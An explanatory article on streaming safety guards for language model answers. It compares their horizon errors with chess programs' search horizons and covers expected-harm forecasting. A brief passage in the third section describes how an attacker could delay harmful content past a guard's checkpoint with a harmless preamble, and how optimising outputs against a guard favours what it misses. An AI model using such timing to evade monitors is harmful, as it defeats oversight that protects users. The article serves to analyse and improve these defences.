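# Horizon effects when judging the safety of partial model outputs

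## What does it mean to judge an answer before it is finished?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that run assistants on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually add a second program called a guard, a classifier that judges whether text is harmful. The guard often has to score an unfinished answer, because the user is already reading it while the model is still writing. A horizon effect is the mistake a guard can make when the text so far looks fine but the harmful part comes soon after. The term comes from chess programming, where a program that searched a fixed number of moves ahead could miss a loss one or two moves later.

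### How an answer reaches the screen

The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For English, OpenAI gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. To produce the next token, the model takes the user's request and everything it has written so far and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it, and feeds the lengthened text back in for the next round. In symbols, token number *i* comes from the distribution

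P(tᵢ | request, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

A guard judging an answer at token tᵢ can read only the prefix, the part of the answer written so far, because nothing after tᵢ exists yet. While the model is writing the fourth sentence, for example, the guard has no fifth sentence to read. Because the choice of token usually involves chance, the same four sentences can lead to quite different fifth sentences.

Streaming means sending tokens to the user as the model produces them. OpenAI's API returns the whole output at once by default, but developers can turn streaming on. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a joke about atoms arrives as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists", and so on.

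The reason to judge an answer before it is finished is to let the user start reading sooner. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* distinguishes the time to the first token from the pace of the tokens after it. Streaming shortens the first and leaves the second roughly unchanged, so the answer is complete no sooner, but the user avoids what NVIDIA calls "dead air". At 60 tokens a second, a short answer of 120 tokens would take two seconds, which most people would tolerate. An answer of 1,200 tokens, around 900 words, would take twenty seconds, which is a long time to look at an empty screen.

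OpenAI warns in its streaming guide that partial completions may be harder to evaluate, which makes moderation more difficult. When a developer requests moderation scores along with an answer, OpenAI returns them only after the full output is available.

### Where the check can go

Suppose a guest asks a hotel's chat assistant about the village's summer festival, and the model writes six sentences. The first three cover the dates, the parade and the food stalls. The fourth mentions a local resident who runs the festival choir. The fifth gives that resident's private contact details, which the hotel's policy forbids. The sixth wishes the guest a pleasant stay. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* puts one or two sentences at about 30 tokens, so 20 tokens per sentence is a reasonable estimate. At that rate, the answer is 120 tokens long, or about 480 characters, and the fifth sentence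 occupies tokens 81 to 100.

The onset is the point where the answer first becomes harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a streaming guard from the company Astroware AI, defines it as the first character of the earliest span that makes the response unsafe. In the hotel's answer, the onset is the start of the fifth sentence. Exposure is the amount of harmful output the user sees before the guard acts. In this example, it can be anything from zero to 20 tokens.

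**Checking the whole answer.** The service waits until the model has finished, runs the guard on the complete text, and then releases or withholds it. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to its Guardrails software, presents this as the default and recommends it where compliance is critical. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a filtered answer that isn't streamed normally comes back with no content, although Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that longer responses can, in rare cases, return a partial result. The user has to wait for the model to write the whole answer and for the guard to check it, which loses the time saved by streaming.

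A service can hold back a short buffer of text, check it, release it, and start on the next chunk. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to a language model, works this way when the developer turns off a setting named "stream_first". According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, a chunk is 200 tokens by default, and the guard also gets the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk for context. The user waits for the first chunk to be generated and checked, and then for another check with each later chunk. Amazon and Microsoft both buffer streamed answers by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* and Microsoft's *Content streaming*.

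Some systems show the user text immediately and run the guard alongside it or slightly behind. NVIDIA's toolkit does this by default once a developer enables streaming. Its "stream_first" setting is on, so each chunk goes to the user before it is checked, and a failed check ends the stream with an error message. Microsoft's Asynchronous Filter works in a similar way. It adds no delay, and Microsoft guarantees that the stop signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending content. According to an older version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation, only customers the company had approved for modified filtering could use this mode. In the newer version, it is available to all customers.

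Anthropic also runs classifiers on streamed answers. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that these classifiers can end an answer midway, and the application then receives the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat any partial output as incomplete and discard it. That is sound advice for the application's records, but a guest may already have read a telephone number in the partial output.

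A service can also combine the arrangements, streaming immediately to most users and delaying output for a minority. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a mild first measure against users who may be violating its policies. The company holds back the stream while it runs extra checks, and if they fail, the user sees no tokens. ChatGPT can similarly delay responses to some biology and cybersecurity requests, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

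### What the guest would read

A guard that scores text as it appears needs a rule for when to stop the answer. HaloGuard 2.0 gives every token a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the answer so far is unsafe. Lenin and colleagues set two thresholds, or scores at which the service acts. The guard flags the answer if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two tokens in a row each score at least 0.70. The verdict is then latched, meaning that later harmless text cannot reverse it.

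Suppose the first six tokens of the hotel's fifth sentence have invented scores of 0.30, 0.55, 0.72, 0.64, 0.81 and 0.88. The third token passes 0.70, but its neighbours don't. The fifth and sixth both pass, so the guard fires at the sixth. If each token appears on screen as soon as the model writes it, exposure is six tokens. A rule that needed only one token above 0.70 would have fired three tokens earlier, but Lenin and colleagues reject it because it also fires on isolated spikes in harmless text.

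Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) use a different stopping rule in *From Judgment to Interference*. Their guard counts the tokens that score above a threshold and stops the answer when the count reaches *k*, a number the service provider chooses. With a threshold of 0.5 and *k* set to 3, the same scores would end the answer at the fourth token. With a smaller *k*, the guard lets less harmful text through but interrupts more harmless answers.

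Here is what the guest gets in each case, assuming the guard detects the offending sentence when it has the whole sentence to check. The 50-token chunk size comes from NVIDIA's sample configuration for low latency.

| Arrangement | What the guest reads | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer checked before release | Nothing, or a notice in its place | None |
| 50-token chunks, each checked before release | Sentences 1 and 2 and half of sentence 3 | None |
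| 50-token chunks, each shown before its check | Sentences 1 to 5 | 20 tokens |
| 200-token chunks, each shown before its check | All six sentences | 20 tokens |
| Every token scored as it appears | Sentences 1 to 4 and six tokens of sentence 5 | 6 tokens |

NVIDIA's default chunk is longer than the entire answer. If text is shown before it is checked, the error message therefore appears only after the user has seen the whole answer. If text is held back, the guard checks the whole answer before any of it is shown. Microsoft's 1,000-character window is about twice the answer's length, so its guarantee would also allow all six sentences through. Other products check much smaller pieces. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), Amazon's agents call the guard every 50 characters by default, roughly a sixteenth of NVIDIA's 200 tokens.

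Preventing exposure also means withholding some harmless text. The 50-token buffer keeps the private details off the screen, but it also withholds the second half of sentence 3 and all of sentence 4, because they are in the same chunk as sentence 5. Checking the whole answer withholds five harmless sentences.

Exposure in tokens is also only a rough measure of damage. Six tokens into the fifth sentence, the guest may have a name and half a telephone number, which is of little use. If the sentence had been an insult, the first word might have done most of the harm.

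### Errors that come with streaming

Any classifier can wrongly flag something harmless or let something harmful pass, which is called a miss. When a guard misses, its scores never reach the threshold, and the guest reads all six sentences without interruption. Both kinds of error occur even when the guard has the complete answer.

Lenin and colleagues identify two more errors that arise only in streaming. The guard can flag a prefix of a response that would have remained safe (a false stop), or it can correctly flag unsafe content only after the user has seen it.

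The hotel example shows why it is hard to avoid both errors. Suppose the model had written the same first four sentences but then sampled a different fifth, one that gives the tourist office's public opening hours. The two answers are identical up to token 80, so a guard that scores the prefix must give both the same score, and more training cannot change that. If the guard stops at the mention of the choir's organiser, it protects the resident in one case and cuts off a good answer in the other. If it waits for the fifth sentence, the harmless answer survives, but the first few private details in the other answer may get out.

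How bad this is depends on how often such a prefix turns out badly. If one in twenty leads to a private disclosure, a guard that always stops at token 80 interrupts nineteen harmless answers for each disclosure it prevents. That seems like a poor tradeoff for a hotel, but it might be a good one for instructions that could get people killed. The classifier's properties can't settle this, so the service has to decide how serious each kind of error is and set its threshold accordingly.

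False stops are also hard to count, because the sentences that would have cleared the answer were never written. Exposure from a late stop is easier to measure, since the log contains the harmful text and the moment of the interruption. To check for a false stop, an operator has to let the model continue the answer out of the user's sight, and even then sees only one of the ways it might have continued.

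Anthropic acknowledges that benign cybersecurity work and beneficial life-science work can set off its classifiers. The company charges for refusals that come before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, those categories included biology but not cybersecurity, which suggests that false positives are more common in cybersecurity. These refusals happen at a prefix of length zero, so we can't infer from them how often classifiers are wrong to stop an answer partway through.

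Checking each chunk of text before release prevents late stops only when the harm is recognisable within that chunk. If the offending sentence comes ten tokens later, running from token 91 to token 110, the boundary of the 50-token buffer falls in the middle of it. The guard sees the first ten tokens alongside a lot of harmless festival news, and may well pass them. The guest then receives them before the guard has seen the rest of the sentence, which would have revealed the harm. Microsoft describes buffered content as "fully vetted" before the user receives it. That can be true of every chunk when it is released without being true of the whole answer. The question for any service that releases text before the answer is complete is therefore whether harm can arrive after the judgement meant to catch it.

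## What is the horizon effect in chess, and how did programs deal with it?

Chess programmers have dealt with a simpler version of this question since the 1950s. A chess program usually has to score a position long before the game ends, and a loss can come just after that position. The rules of chess are exact, so anyone can play on from there and check whether the score was right.

### Scoring a game that is too long to finish

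In principle, a machine could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards from the results. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) showed that this is impractical because there are too many lines to check. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about a thousand possibilities for one move by each side and about 10¹²⁰ for a forty-move game. A machine checking a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

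The possible lines of play form a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each new position has branches of its own. One move by one side is a ply, a term that Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, traces to the computer scientist Arthur Samuel. The whole tree is too large to search, so the program follows it to a fixed depth, say four plies, and stops.

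The program then needs a score for positions where nobody has won yet, which an evaluation function computes from what is on the board. Shannon's sample function gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, and subtracts Black's total from White's. It also takes off half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth for each available move. A king counts 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else.

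The program chooses a move by working back from these scores. White wants a high score and Black a low one, so the program takes the highest score on White's turns and the lowest on Black's. Programmers call this minimax. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move and expects +1.

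Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to search. With Marsland's average of 35 legal moves, a four-ply tree ends in about 1.5 million positions and a six-ply tree in about 1.8 billion. Nearly all programs use alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the result. If the program tries the best move first every time, four plies need only 2,449 end positions and six plies 85,749. Pruning lets programs search much deeper, but they still have to stop at some depth, called the horizon.

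### How a program loses five points to save three

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and former world correspondence chess champion, named the horizon effect. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) describes unpredictable errors caused by the interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for stopping the search. Researchers had been reporting examples since 1952, but nobody had properly worked out the causes. Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), explains that the errors occur because anything the evaluation function can't detect at the end of the search doesn't exist for the program.

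Suppose Black can trap and capture White's bishop no matter what White does. White moves, Black closes the trap, White moves again, and Black takes the bishop at ply 4. The program searches four plies, so every ordinary move scores −3.

White can also push a pawn to attack a black piece. Black's best reply is to capture the pawn. These two plies delay the loss of the bishop until ply 6, so the four-ply search stops with White a pawn down and the bishop still on the board, which scores −1. Since −1 is better than −3, the program gives up the pawn. On the program's next turn, the bishop faces the same threat, and the program makes the same calculation.

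| White's turn | Points already lost | Score of an ordinary move | Score of giving up a pawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Second | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| Third, with no such pawn left | 2 | −5 | not available |

A player who accepted the loss at the start would be down 3 points. The program is down 5, although each of its choices was correct according to the scores it had.

Deeper search helps, but how much it helps depends on what is at stake. After *k* pawns, the bishop falls at ply 4 + 2*k*, so a search of depth *D* misses the capture if

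4 + 2*k* > *D*.

At six plies, the program must sacrifice two pawns instead of one to hide the loss of the bishop, and this still scores better than losing the bishop. At eight plies, it would have to sacrifice three pawns, which are worth as much as the bishop, so it gains nothing. But searching deeper does not always solve the problem. If the doomed piece is a queen, worth 9, sacrificing pawns still scores better at eighteen plies, provided White has eight suitable pawns.

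Marsland gives a position in which a bishop is attacking Black's queen, and Black pushes four pawns, one after another, into the bishop's path. White takes each pawn. These moves fill eight plies, so an eight-ply search can score the line as losing four pawns but saving the queen. Berliner had seen programs play like this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to a hopeless position.

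People also learned to provoke the error. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, republishes a 1983 article about beating the chess computers then on sale. In one position, White can capture a trapped knight immediately, but Black's pawns then win the game. Friedel's trick was to move White's king away instead. Against one popular machine, this put the capture far enough off that delaying moves could push it past the horizon. The computer gave up two pawns to keep the knight, and the game was a draw. Friedel explains that if White's king had stayed beside the knight, the computer would have found the loss unavoidable, ignored it and won. The error occurred only when the loss was close enough to the horizon for a small delay to change the score.

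### Taking a gain too early

Berliner calls this kind of postponement the negative horizon effect. He also describes a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a gain too early or counts one that won't last. He thought other researchers had largely overlooked it.

In one of his positions, White would like a knight on a strong central square, but Black can drive it away with a simple pawn move. The program searches five plies. It finds that if it first exchanges a pair of pawns and then a pair of rooks, the knight reaches the square at ply 5, and the search stops before Black's pawn move at ply 6. The exchanges only fill four plies, but the program makes the first one and can't undo it when its search on the next turn reaches the pawn move.

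In another of his examples, the program makes a real gain but misses a larger one. White has a pawn close to becoming a queen. If White pushes it immediately, Black has to give up a knight for it, and White is two points better off within three plies. If White made two quiet bishop moves first, it could force the pawn through safely and gain eight points. A three-ply search can't reach that gain, so the program takes the two points and then has to checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult.

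A slightly deeper search would have shown that moving the knight to the centre was pointless, but Berliner doesn't blame the search for the wasted pawn. He argues that the program needs the knowledge that a gain it has found may be available in a better form, and a way to look for that form. It could then treat the pawn "like money in the bank" until it had compared the ways of using it.

### Playing out the captures first

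Shannon had already noticed that a score taken in the middle of an exchange is meaningless. When White's queen takes Black's queen, White is nine points ahead until Black recaptures. He therefore wanted programs to score only "relatively quiescent" positions, and he sketched a test for unsettled ones. A position is unsettled if a less valuable piece is attacking a more valuable one, if a piece has more attackers than defenders, or if one side can be put in check. The program would follow a line until it reached a settled position, going at least two moves deep and never more than about ten.

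Quiescence search is the form of this idea that most programs adopted. It starts where the main search stops:

1. The program computes the ordinary static score of the position, meaning the score without any further moves.
2. It lists the captures available to the side whose turn it is. Some programs add promotions and replies to check.
3. It makes each of these moves and repeats the procedure from the other side's point of view.
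4. It returns the static score or the best result from the captures, whichever is better for the side to move.

The static score is a lower bound because neither player has to capture. Suppose material is level and the main search ends with White's queen taking a knight that a pawn defends. The static score is +3 for White. Black, to move, can stay 3 points behind or take the queen and be 6 ahead. Black takes the queen, no captures remain, and the line scores −6 for White instead of +3.

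Suppose Black's only capture is to take a defended pawn with the queen, which wins one point and then loses nine. The lower bound lets Black decline the capture, so the score stays level. Without it, the program would score the position as if Black had to capture.

A line ends when no captures remain. It can also end earlier if the score is already so good for one side that the opponent would have avoided the position, as in sample code from UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999). Captures must eventually run out because each one takes a piece off the board, but according to the same lecture notes, a program that also follows checks can go on forever unless it has some other limit.

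The search can also become unmanageable even if it is finite. If a program follows two moves at each of six extra plies, every position at the horizon leads to 2⁶, or 64, end positions. If it follows ten moves at each ply, every position leads to a million. A program that treats every attack and threat as a sign of an unsettled position ends up searching most of the tree that the depth limit was supposed to cut off.

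Programmers kept the list of moves in quiescence search short, which is why a program can still lose the bishop in Berliner's original example. In his position, the white bishop can retreat from one pawn, but another black pawn can then advance and trap it. A three-ply search covers the retreat and the second pawn's advance, and the captures that follow show that the bishop is lost. If White first plays a pawn advance that Black has to answer, the three plies end right after the retreat. From there the program looks only at captures. The pawn move that traps the bishop isn't a capture, so quiescence search skips it and evaluates the bishop as safe.

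Berliner attributes the horizon effect to the way these programs combine a main search, which considers quiet moves, with a quiescence search, which does not. Any delaying move that pushes a problem out of the main search and into the quiescence search improves the score without solving the problem. Marsland notes that forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and threats of checkmate cause similar trouble.

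The lower bound also contributes to the error, because it assumes that a side which doesn't capture can at least keep what it has. In the numerical example, the search ends on White's turn with a pawn gone and the trap already closed. White has no useful capture, so quiescence search returns −1, even though Black can take the bishop whatever White plays.

Richard Greenblatt, who wrote one of the strongest programs of the 1960s, had it search each new best line two plies further to see whether the advantage survived. This catches the bishop error, but Berliner points out that it works only for threats that take one move to carry out.

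His own remedy was to use the same rules throughout and follow only moves that had some reason behind them, which made the search depend on how well it recognised the moves that mattered. His program, CAPS-II, regularly searched ten plies ahead, while its best rivals reached five. It solved some deep tactical problems that they could not. It also missed some that a shallow search of every move would have solved, and it played poorly over a whole game.

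### Extending the lines that need it

Later programs mostly kept the full-width search and added depth in selected places. The simplest case is check, where the player has few legal replies, so searching the line further takes little computation. Checks are also convenient delaying moves, because a check and its reply use up two plies and may leave everything else unchanged. Marsland describes programs that add one ply to the search for each check in the line, which restores half the depth used by the delay.

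Singular extensions apply to any position where one move is much better than all the others. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions*, the idea goes back to a 1986 tournament game between the programs Bebe and Lachex. The game entered a long sequence in which each side had only one good move at every turn. Neither program's search showed who would come out ahead until near the end, when both suddenly evaluated Bebe's position as lost.

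To find a singular move, the program takes the move that looks best and runs a shallower search on the alternatives, only to check whether any of them scores within a set margin of it. If the best move scores 0 and the margin is one pawn, the program checks whether any alternative reaches −1. If none does, the best move is singular and the program searches it more deeply. This detects forced sequences without any knowledge of forks or trapped bishops. A quiet threat that leaves the opponent several plausible answers doesn't trigger the deeper search.

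Theory gives a reason to search such positions more deeply. According to the wiki, a 1988 result by Günther Schrüfer applies to simplified games in which every end position is scored as a win or a loss. If too many positions depend on a single good move, a uniform search beyond a certain depth gives worse results the deeper it goes. Schrüfer's limit is one position in *B*, excluding those on the main line, where *B* is the number of moves available, or about one in 36 for a typical chess middlegame. Real programs use finer scores, so the limit doesn't transfer exactly, but it is evidence against assuming that an extra ply everywhere must help.

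ChipTest, the first program to use singular extensions, won the North American computer chess championship in 1987. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988), who built it, thought the extensions were the major factor in the win, though many people credited its speed. Campbell and Hsu later worked on Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In their paper *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list a strong emphasis on search extensions among the reasons for that result, along with special chips, parallel computing and a complex evaluation function.

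Reliable measurements of what an extension is worth came much later. Anantharaman (1991) complained that measuring a program's strength to within 20 rating points took a vast amount of computation. By 2018, the developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source program, could run 60,000 games per test, which reduced the statistical error to about 1.8 points. They switched off one search feature at a time. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* (2018) records that singular extensions were worth about 60 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess. A 60-point lead means an expected score of about 58.5%. Razoring, a way of cutting off unpromising lines near the horizon, was worth about 2 points.

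Sixty points is a large gain for one feature in a program that was already very strong. But the test measures only games won, so it doesn't separate the effect on horizon errors from other improvements that searching forced lines more deeply might bring.

Iterative deepening addresses a more practical problem, which is that a fixed-depth search may run out of time before it finishes. The program instead searches one ply deep, then two, then three, until time runs out. Early experimenters were surprised to find that this often took less time than searching straight to the full depth. The program uses the results of each round to decide which moves to try first in the next, and alpha-beta pruning works best when the good moves come first. But every round still has a horizon. If White had only one pawn to give in the bishop example, the program would choose the sacrifice after the four-ply round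 and reject it after the six-ply round, so whether it played the sacrifice would depend on when time ran out.

### What greater depth and learned scores changed

Belle, a machine with special hardware for chess, earned a US Master rating in 1983, disproving Berliner's 1973 claim that programs of the prevailing type could never be extended to play at Master level. The rating also brought a prize from a fund that Berliner administered. Belle had won the 1980 world computer championship, and Marsland considers its victory over a more selective program perhaps the best evidence at the time that deeper search could make up for missing knowledge.

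The Stockfish project's page *Useful data* shows how much a modern chess program gains from extra search time. In a match of 1,000 games, a version with eight times as long to think won 561, lost 5 and drew the rest, a gain of about 218 Elo points. Newer versions also reach the same depth by examining fewer positions. Stockfish 10 examined about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49 from the opening position.

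These depths aren't comparable to the four plies in the bishop example, because the program discards almost every line. Stockfish 17 reached depth 50 after searching about 420 million positions, whereas a complete tree of 50 plies with 35 moves at each would have around 10⁷⁷ positions. The program can therefore miss a loss at ply 10 if it has wrongly discarded the move that leads there. Marsland reports that David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote the champion program Chess 4.6, regarded this as the main design problem of selective search. A deep search of this kind has an uneven horizon, whose position depends on which moves the program rates as worth searching.

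In 2020 Stockfish also changed its evaluation function to a neural network. Experts had written the old function by hand, combining many chess concepts roughly as Shannon had suggested. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained the network on scores from moderately deep searches of millions of positions. The score at the horizon therefore includes an estimate of what some further searching would find. A network of this kind could give a lower score to a position with a trapped bishop before the search reaches the capture, if similar bishops were usually lost in its training data.

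The network slowed Stockfish's search, but better scores at the horizon more than made up for this, and the program became much stronger. SamCopeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new Stockfish examined about half as many positions per second as the old one. In the project's own tournaments, version 12, the first release with the network, gained between 174 and 217 points over version 11, depending on the set of openings. The Stockfish project credits the gain to both the network and the retuning of the rest of the program.

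The meaning of the score has changed too. Shannon's function mostly counts what is on the board. Stockfish now scales its scores so that 100, an advantage of one pawn, means a 50% chance of winning from that position against itself under set test conditions. The score is therefore a forecast, which can be wrong about a particular position. The network learned from searches that had their own horizons, so its training provided no direct evidence about anything that regularly lies beyond them.

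Friedel found in 2020 that he could no longer reproduce the old blunders. Even with a thousandth of a second per move, a small program running in a web browser won a position that many 1983 machines would have failed to win. He added, though, that some positions are still easy for people and extremely hard for programs. A reader of his article gave an example in which White gives up a rook to reach a draw. Black stays far ahead in material but can never make progress, and the reader reported that most programs still score the position as a win for Black. If neither side can force anything, the draw becomes official only under the fifty-move rule, a hundred plies after the last capture or pawn move.

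## Can harm in text slip past a partial judgement in the same way?

Harm in text can arrive after a guard has passed everything before it. But in the chess blunder, the program not only overlooked the loss of the bishop; it then gave up pawns because its own score made the delay look like an improvement. An ordinary language model has no such reason to delay harm. Whether late harm systematically escapes a partial judgement depends on what the score measures and how the model came to produce the text.

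### Where chess and text differ

The kind of chess program that Berliner described picks its move by comparing the scores of a great many lines, so if one of them hides the loss, the search is likely to find that line. The guard's score, by contrast, doesn't affect which tokens a language model picks. The model may write four harmless sentences before a harmful one, but it would have written the same four without the guard.

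A streaming guard also has no fixed depth. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies about the simplest possible arrangement, which reads a score at every step and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. If the harmful part comes ten tokens later, the guard reads it then. The chess program could push the loss of its bishop out of view again on every turn, but a guard that keeps scoring to the end of the answer eventually reads every token.

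By then it may be too late, because a service can't recall text that the user has read, just as the program can't take back its pawn. One response is to check each token before releasing it, as *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does. This keeps a recognisably harmful token off the screen, but not tokens that become harmful only once others follow them, such as the first digits of a resident's telephone number.

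Delaying is easier in text than in chess. The chess program gave up a pawn for each postponement and eventually ran out of pawns. A model can put as much harmless prose before a harmful sentence as the maximum answer length allows, without giving anything up. So if something does start to reward delay, there is little in the text itself to limit it.

The other big difference is that the rules of chess determine whether the bishop is lost, whereas people have to judge whether an answer is harmful, and they disagree. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 answers, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. The bishop in Berliner's negative horizon effect is also lost whatever the program does, but the harm in an unfinished answer usually isn't inevitable. The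 hotel's assistant could still give the tourist office's number instead of the resident's.

### Three ways for harm to come late

Sometimes harm comes late in an answer without anyone having planned it. In the hotel example, the private number happens to come after the parade and the food stalls.

Harm in ordinary answers doesn't seem to slip past a partial judgement very often. Mishra and colleagues collected 41,944 answers from seven open models, of which 3.66% were harmful. They trained five guards on complete answers and tested them on partial ones. With the first 30% of an answer, the guards reached about 85–95% of their whole-answer performance, measured by how well their scores separated harmful answers from harmless ones across all thresholds. This makes sense if most harmful answers in the collection begin by agreeing to a harmful request, since an opening like "Sure! Here is how"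 is already good evidence that the answer is harmful. But an average over many answers can hide a minority where the harm comes at the end. The experiment also didn't measure how much harmful text users would have read before a guard stopped the answer, because it scored prefixes at fixed points instead of running a guard from the first token.

Text can also pass because someone selected it for its partial score. A company might have its model write several openings and keep the one the guard scores as safest, or train the model to write openings that score well. This is much closer to the chess program, because the procedure compares scores and so favours whatever the guard misses.

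Some users want the harmful part to appear late. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows how the guard works could open with a harmless preamble or hold the harmful part back until after a checkpoint. The model still isn't searching for a good score, but the user may be, by trying one request after another. Friedel's trick with the king exploited the chess computers of 1983 in a similar way.

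### Harm so far and harm to come

What a guard can do about any of this depends on which of two quantities it estimates.

A harm-so-far score measures whether the prefix is already harmful. If later text can't undo the harm, a perfect score of this kind is 0 up to the onset and 1 from there on. An expected-harm score is a forecast of how harmful the finished answer will be, given the prefix. It takes every way the answer might continue, asks how harmful the completed text would be, and weights each result by its probability:

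expected harm = Σ P(continuation | request, prefix) × Harm(prefix + continuation).

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, draw this distinction and build a guard called StreamGuard on the expected-harm score. Their example is the unfinished sentence "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, so its harm-so-far score can be low, but its expected-harm score is already high if the likely continuations are instructions. *ForeSight* (2026) uses a predictor that reads the model's internal state after only the first token and estimates from that alone whether the complete answer will be harmful.

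A forecast of harm can also be low for an answer that turns out to be harmful. Many harmful answers begin with "The" or "I", but so do many more harmless ones. Kavumba and colleagues want such prefixes to get low scores even when the answer becomes unsafe, because most continuations are safe. Marking every prefix of a harmful answer as harmful would train a guard to treat the word "The" as a sign of harm.

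Chess programs made the same change in how they score positions, from Shannon's count of the pieces to Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning.

### How an exact forecast moves

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, works out the mathematics of the expected-harm score. Write y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of an answer and let Harm be a number between 0 and 1 that some judge gives to the finished text. Young defines

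hₜ = E[Harm | y₁, …, yₜ],

the average harm of the finished answer given its first *t* tokens. The average runs over the continuations that this particular model would write, with the probabilities it would give them. Before the first token, h₀ is the average harm for the request. After the last token nothing remains to average over, so the forecast equals the harm of the actual answer.

The forecast is a martingale, which means that its expected value after the next token equals its value now. The proof is short:

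1. After *t* − 1 tokens, the model picks the next token *v* with probability P(*v* | prefix).
2. If it picks *v*, the new forecast is the average harm of all answers that continue from the prefix with *v*.
3. The expected new forecast is therefore the sum, over every possible *v*, of P(*v* | prefix) times that average.
4. This sum covers every continuation of the prefix exactly once, with its proper weight. It has only sorted them by their first token. So it equals the average harm over all continuations of the prefix, which is hₜ₋₁.

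In the hotel example, one answer in twenty disclosed private details after the fourth sentence, so h₈₀ is 0.05. Suppose the next token is "Call" with probability 0.1, after which the forecast is 0.41, and something else with probability 0.9, after which it is 0.01. The average is still 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05. The forecast rises by 0.36 one time in ten and falls by 0.04 the other nine times. In a typical harmless answer, the forecast therefore sinks slowly. Occasional steep rises balance these small falls, but someone watching only harmless answers can see what looks like a downward trend.

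Applying the same step repeatedly shows that the average forecast at any later token equals the forecast now. If harm is a yes-or-no matter, 5% of the prefixes with a forecast of 0.05 end in harm. Nobody who has read the same prefix can predict whether an exact forecast will next move up or down on average. The chess program's score, by contrast, fell turn after turn, and anyone who had watched the program lose a few bishops could have predicted the decline.

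Young calls each change an innovation:

Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁.

The harm of a finished answer is the starting forecast plus all the innovations along the way. Innovations at different tokens are uncorrelated, because whatever happened earlier, the expected value of the next change is still zero. The variances therefore simply add up:

Var(Harm) = I₁ + I₂ + … + I_T, where Iₜ = E[Δₜ²]

and *T* is the length of the answer. Each Iₜ, which Young calls the harm information at position *t*, is the share of the initial uncertainty about harm that the token at that position removes on average. A token that could hardly have made any difference contributes almost nothing. The token that decides between a refusal and a set of instructions may contribute a lot.

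This decomposition gives a precise meaning to the idea that harm comes late. For a given request and model, one can ask how much of the variance remains after 50 or 500 tokens. Young also uses it to derive where in an answer safety training can change a model's behaviour.

All of this takes the harm score as given. Young notes that in practice the score comes from a model trained on limited data, which may be unreliable. If the judge overlooks a kind of harm that comes at the end of long answers, hₜ will miss it too, because it forecasts the judge's score exactly. The analysis also covers only a single answer to a fixed request, so it doesn't deal with harm that builds up over a conversation.

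### Where harm becomes settled

Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest number of tokens that determines whether the answer is harmful. After that point, every Iₜ is zero and the forecast stops changing.

Young's horizon is easily confused with the chess horizon because they share a name. In chess, the loss of the bishop may lie just beyond the horizon, whereas nothing about harm remains to be discovered past Young's. The chess horizon also depends on the program doing the scoring, so a faster computer pushes it back. Young's depends on the model that writes the text, the request and the definition of harm, so a better guard does not move it.

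Suppose the first sentence of a model's answer always settles whether it complies with a certain request. If it complies, the first dangerous detail appears at token 200. The harm horizon is then around token 20, and a guard with an exact forecast could stop the answer there, while one with a harm-so-far score would wait until token 200. In practice the horizon is rarely so sharp, because a model that samples from its whole vocabulary has a tiny chance of going wrong until it stops writing. The useful measure for a guard is therefore how early most of the variance disappears.

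Experiments that restart a model from different points in its text offer some evidence. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They chose requests where the outcome depended heavily on which reasoning the model produced. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, had the model finish ten times from each cut, and scored how far the answers complied. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the spread of outcomes dropped sharply near the start, in many cases after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with explicit safety training, the spread narrowed gradually over the whole reasoning.

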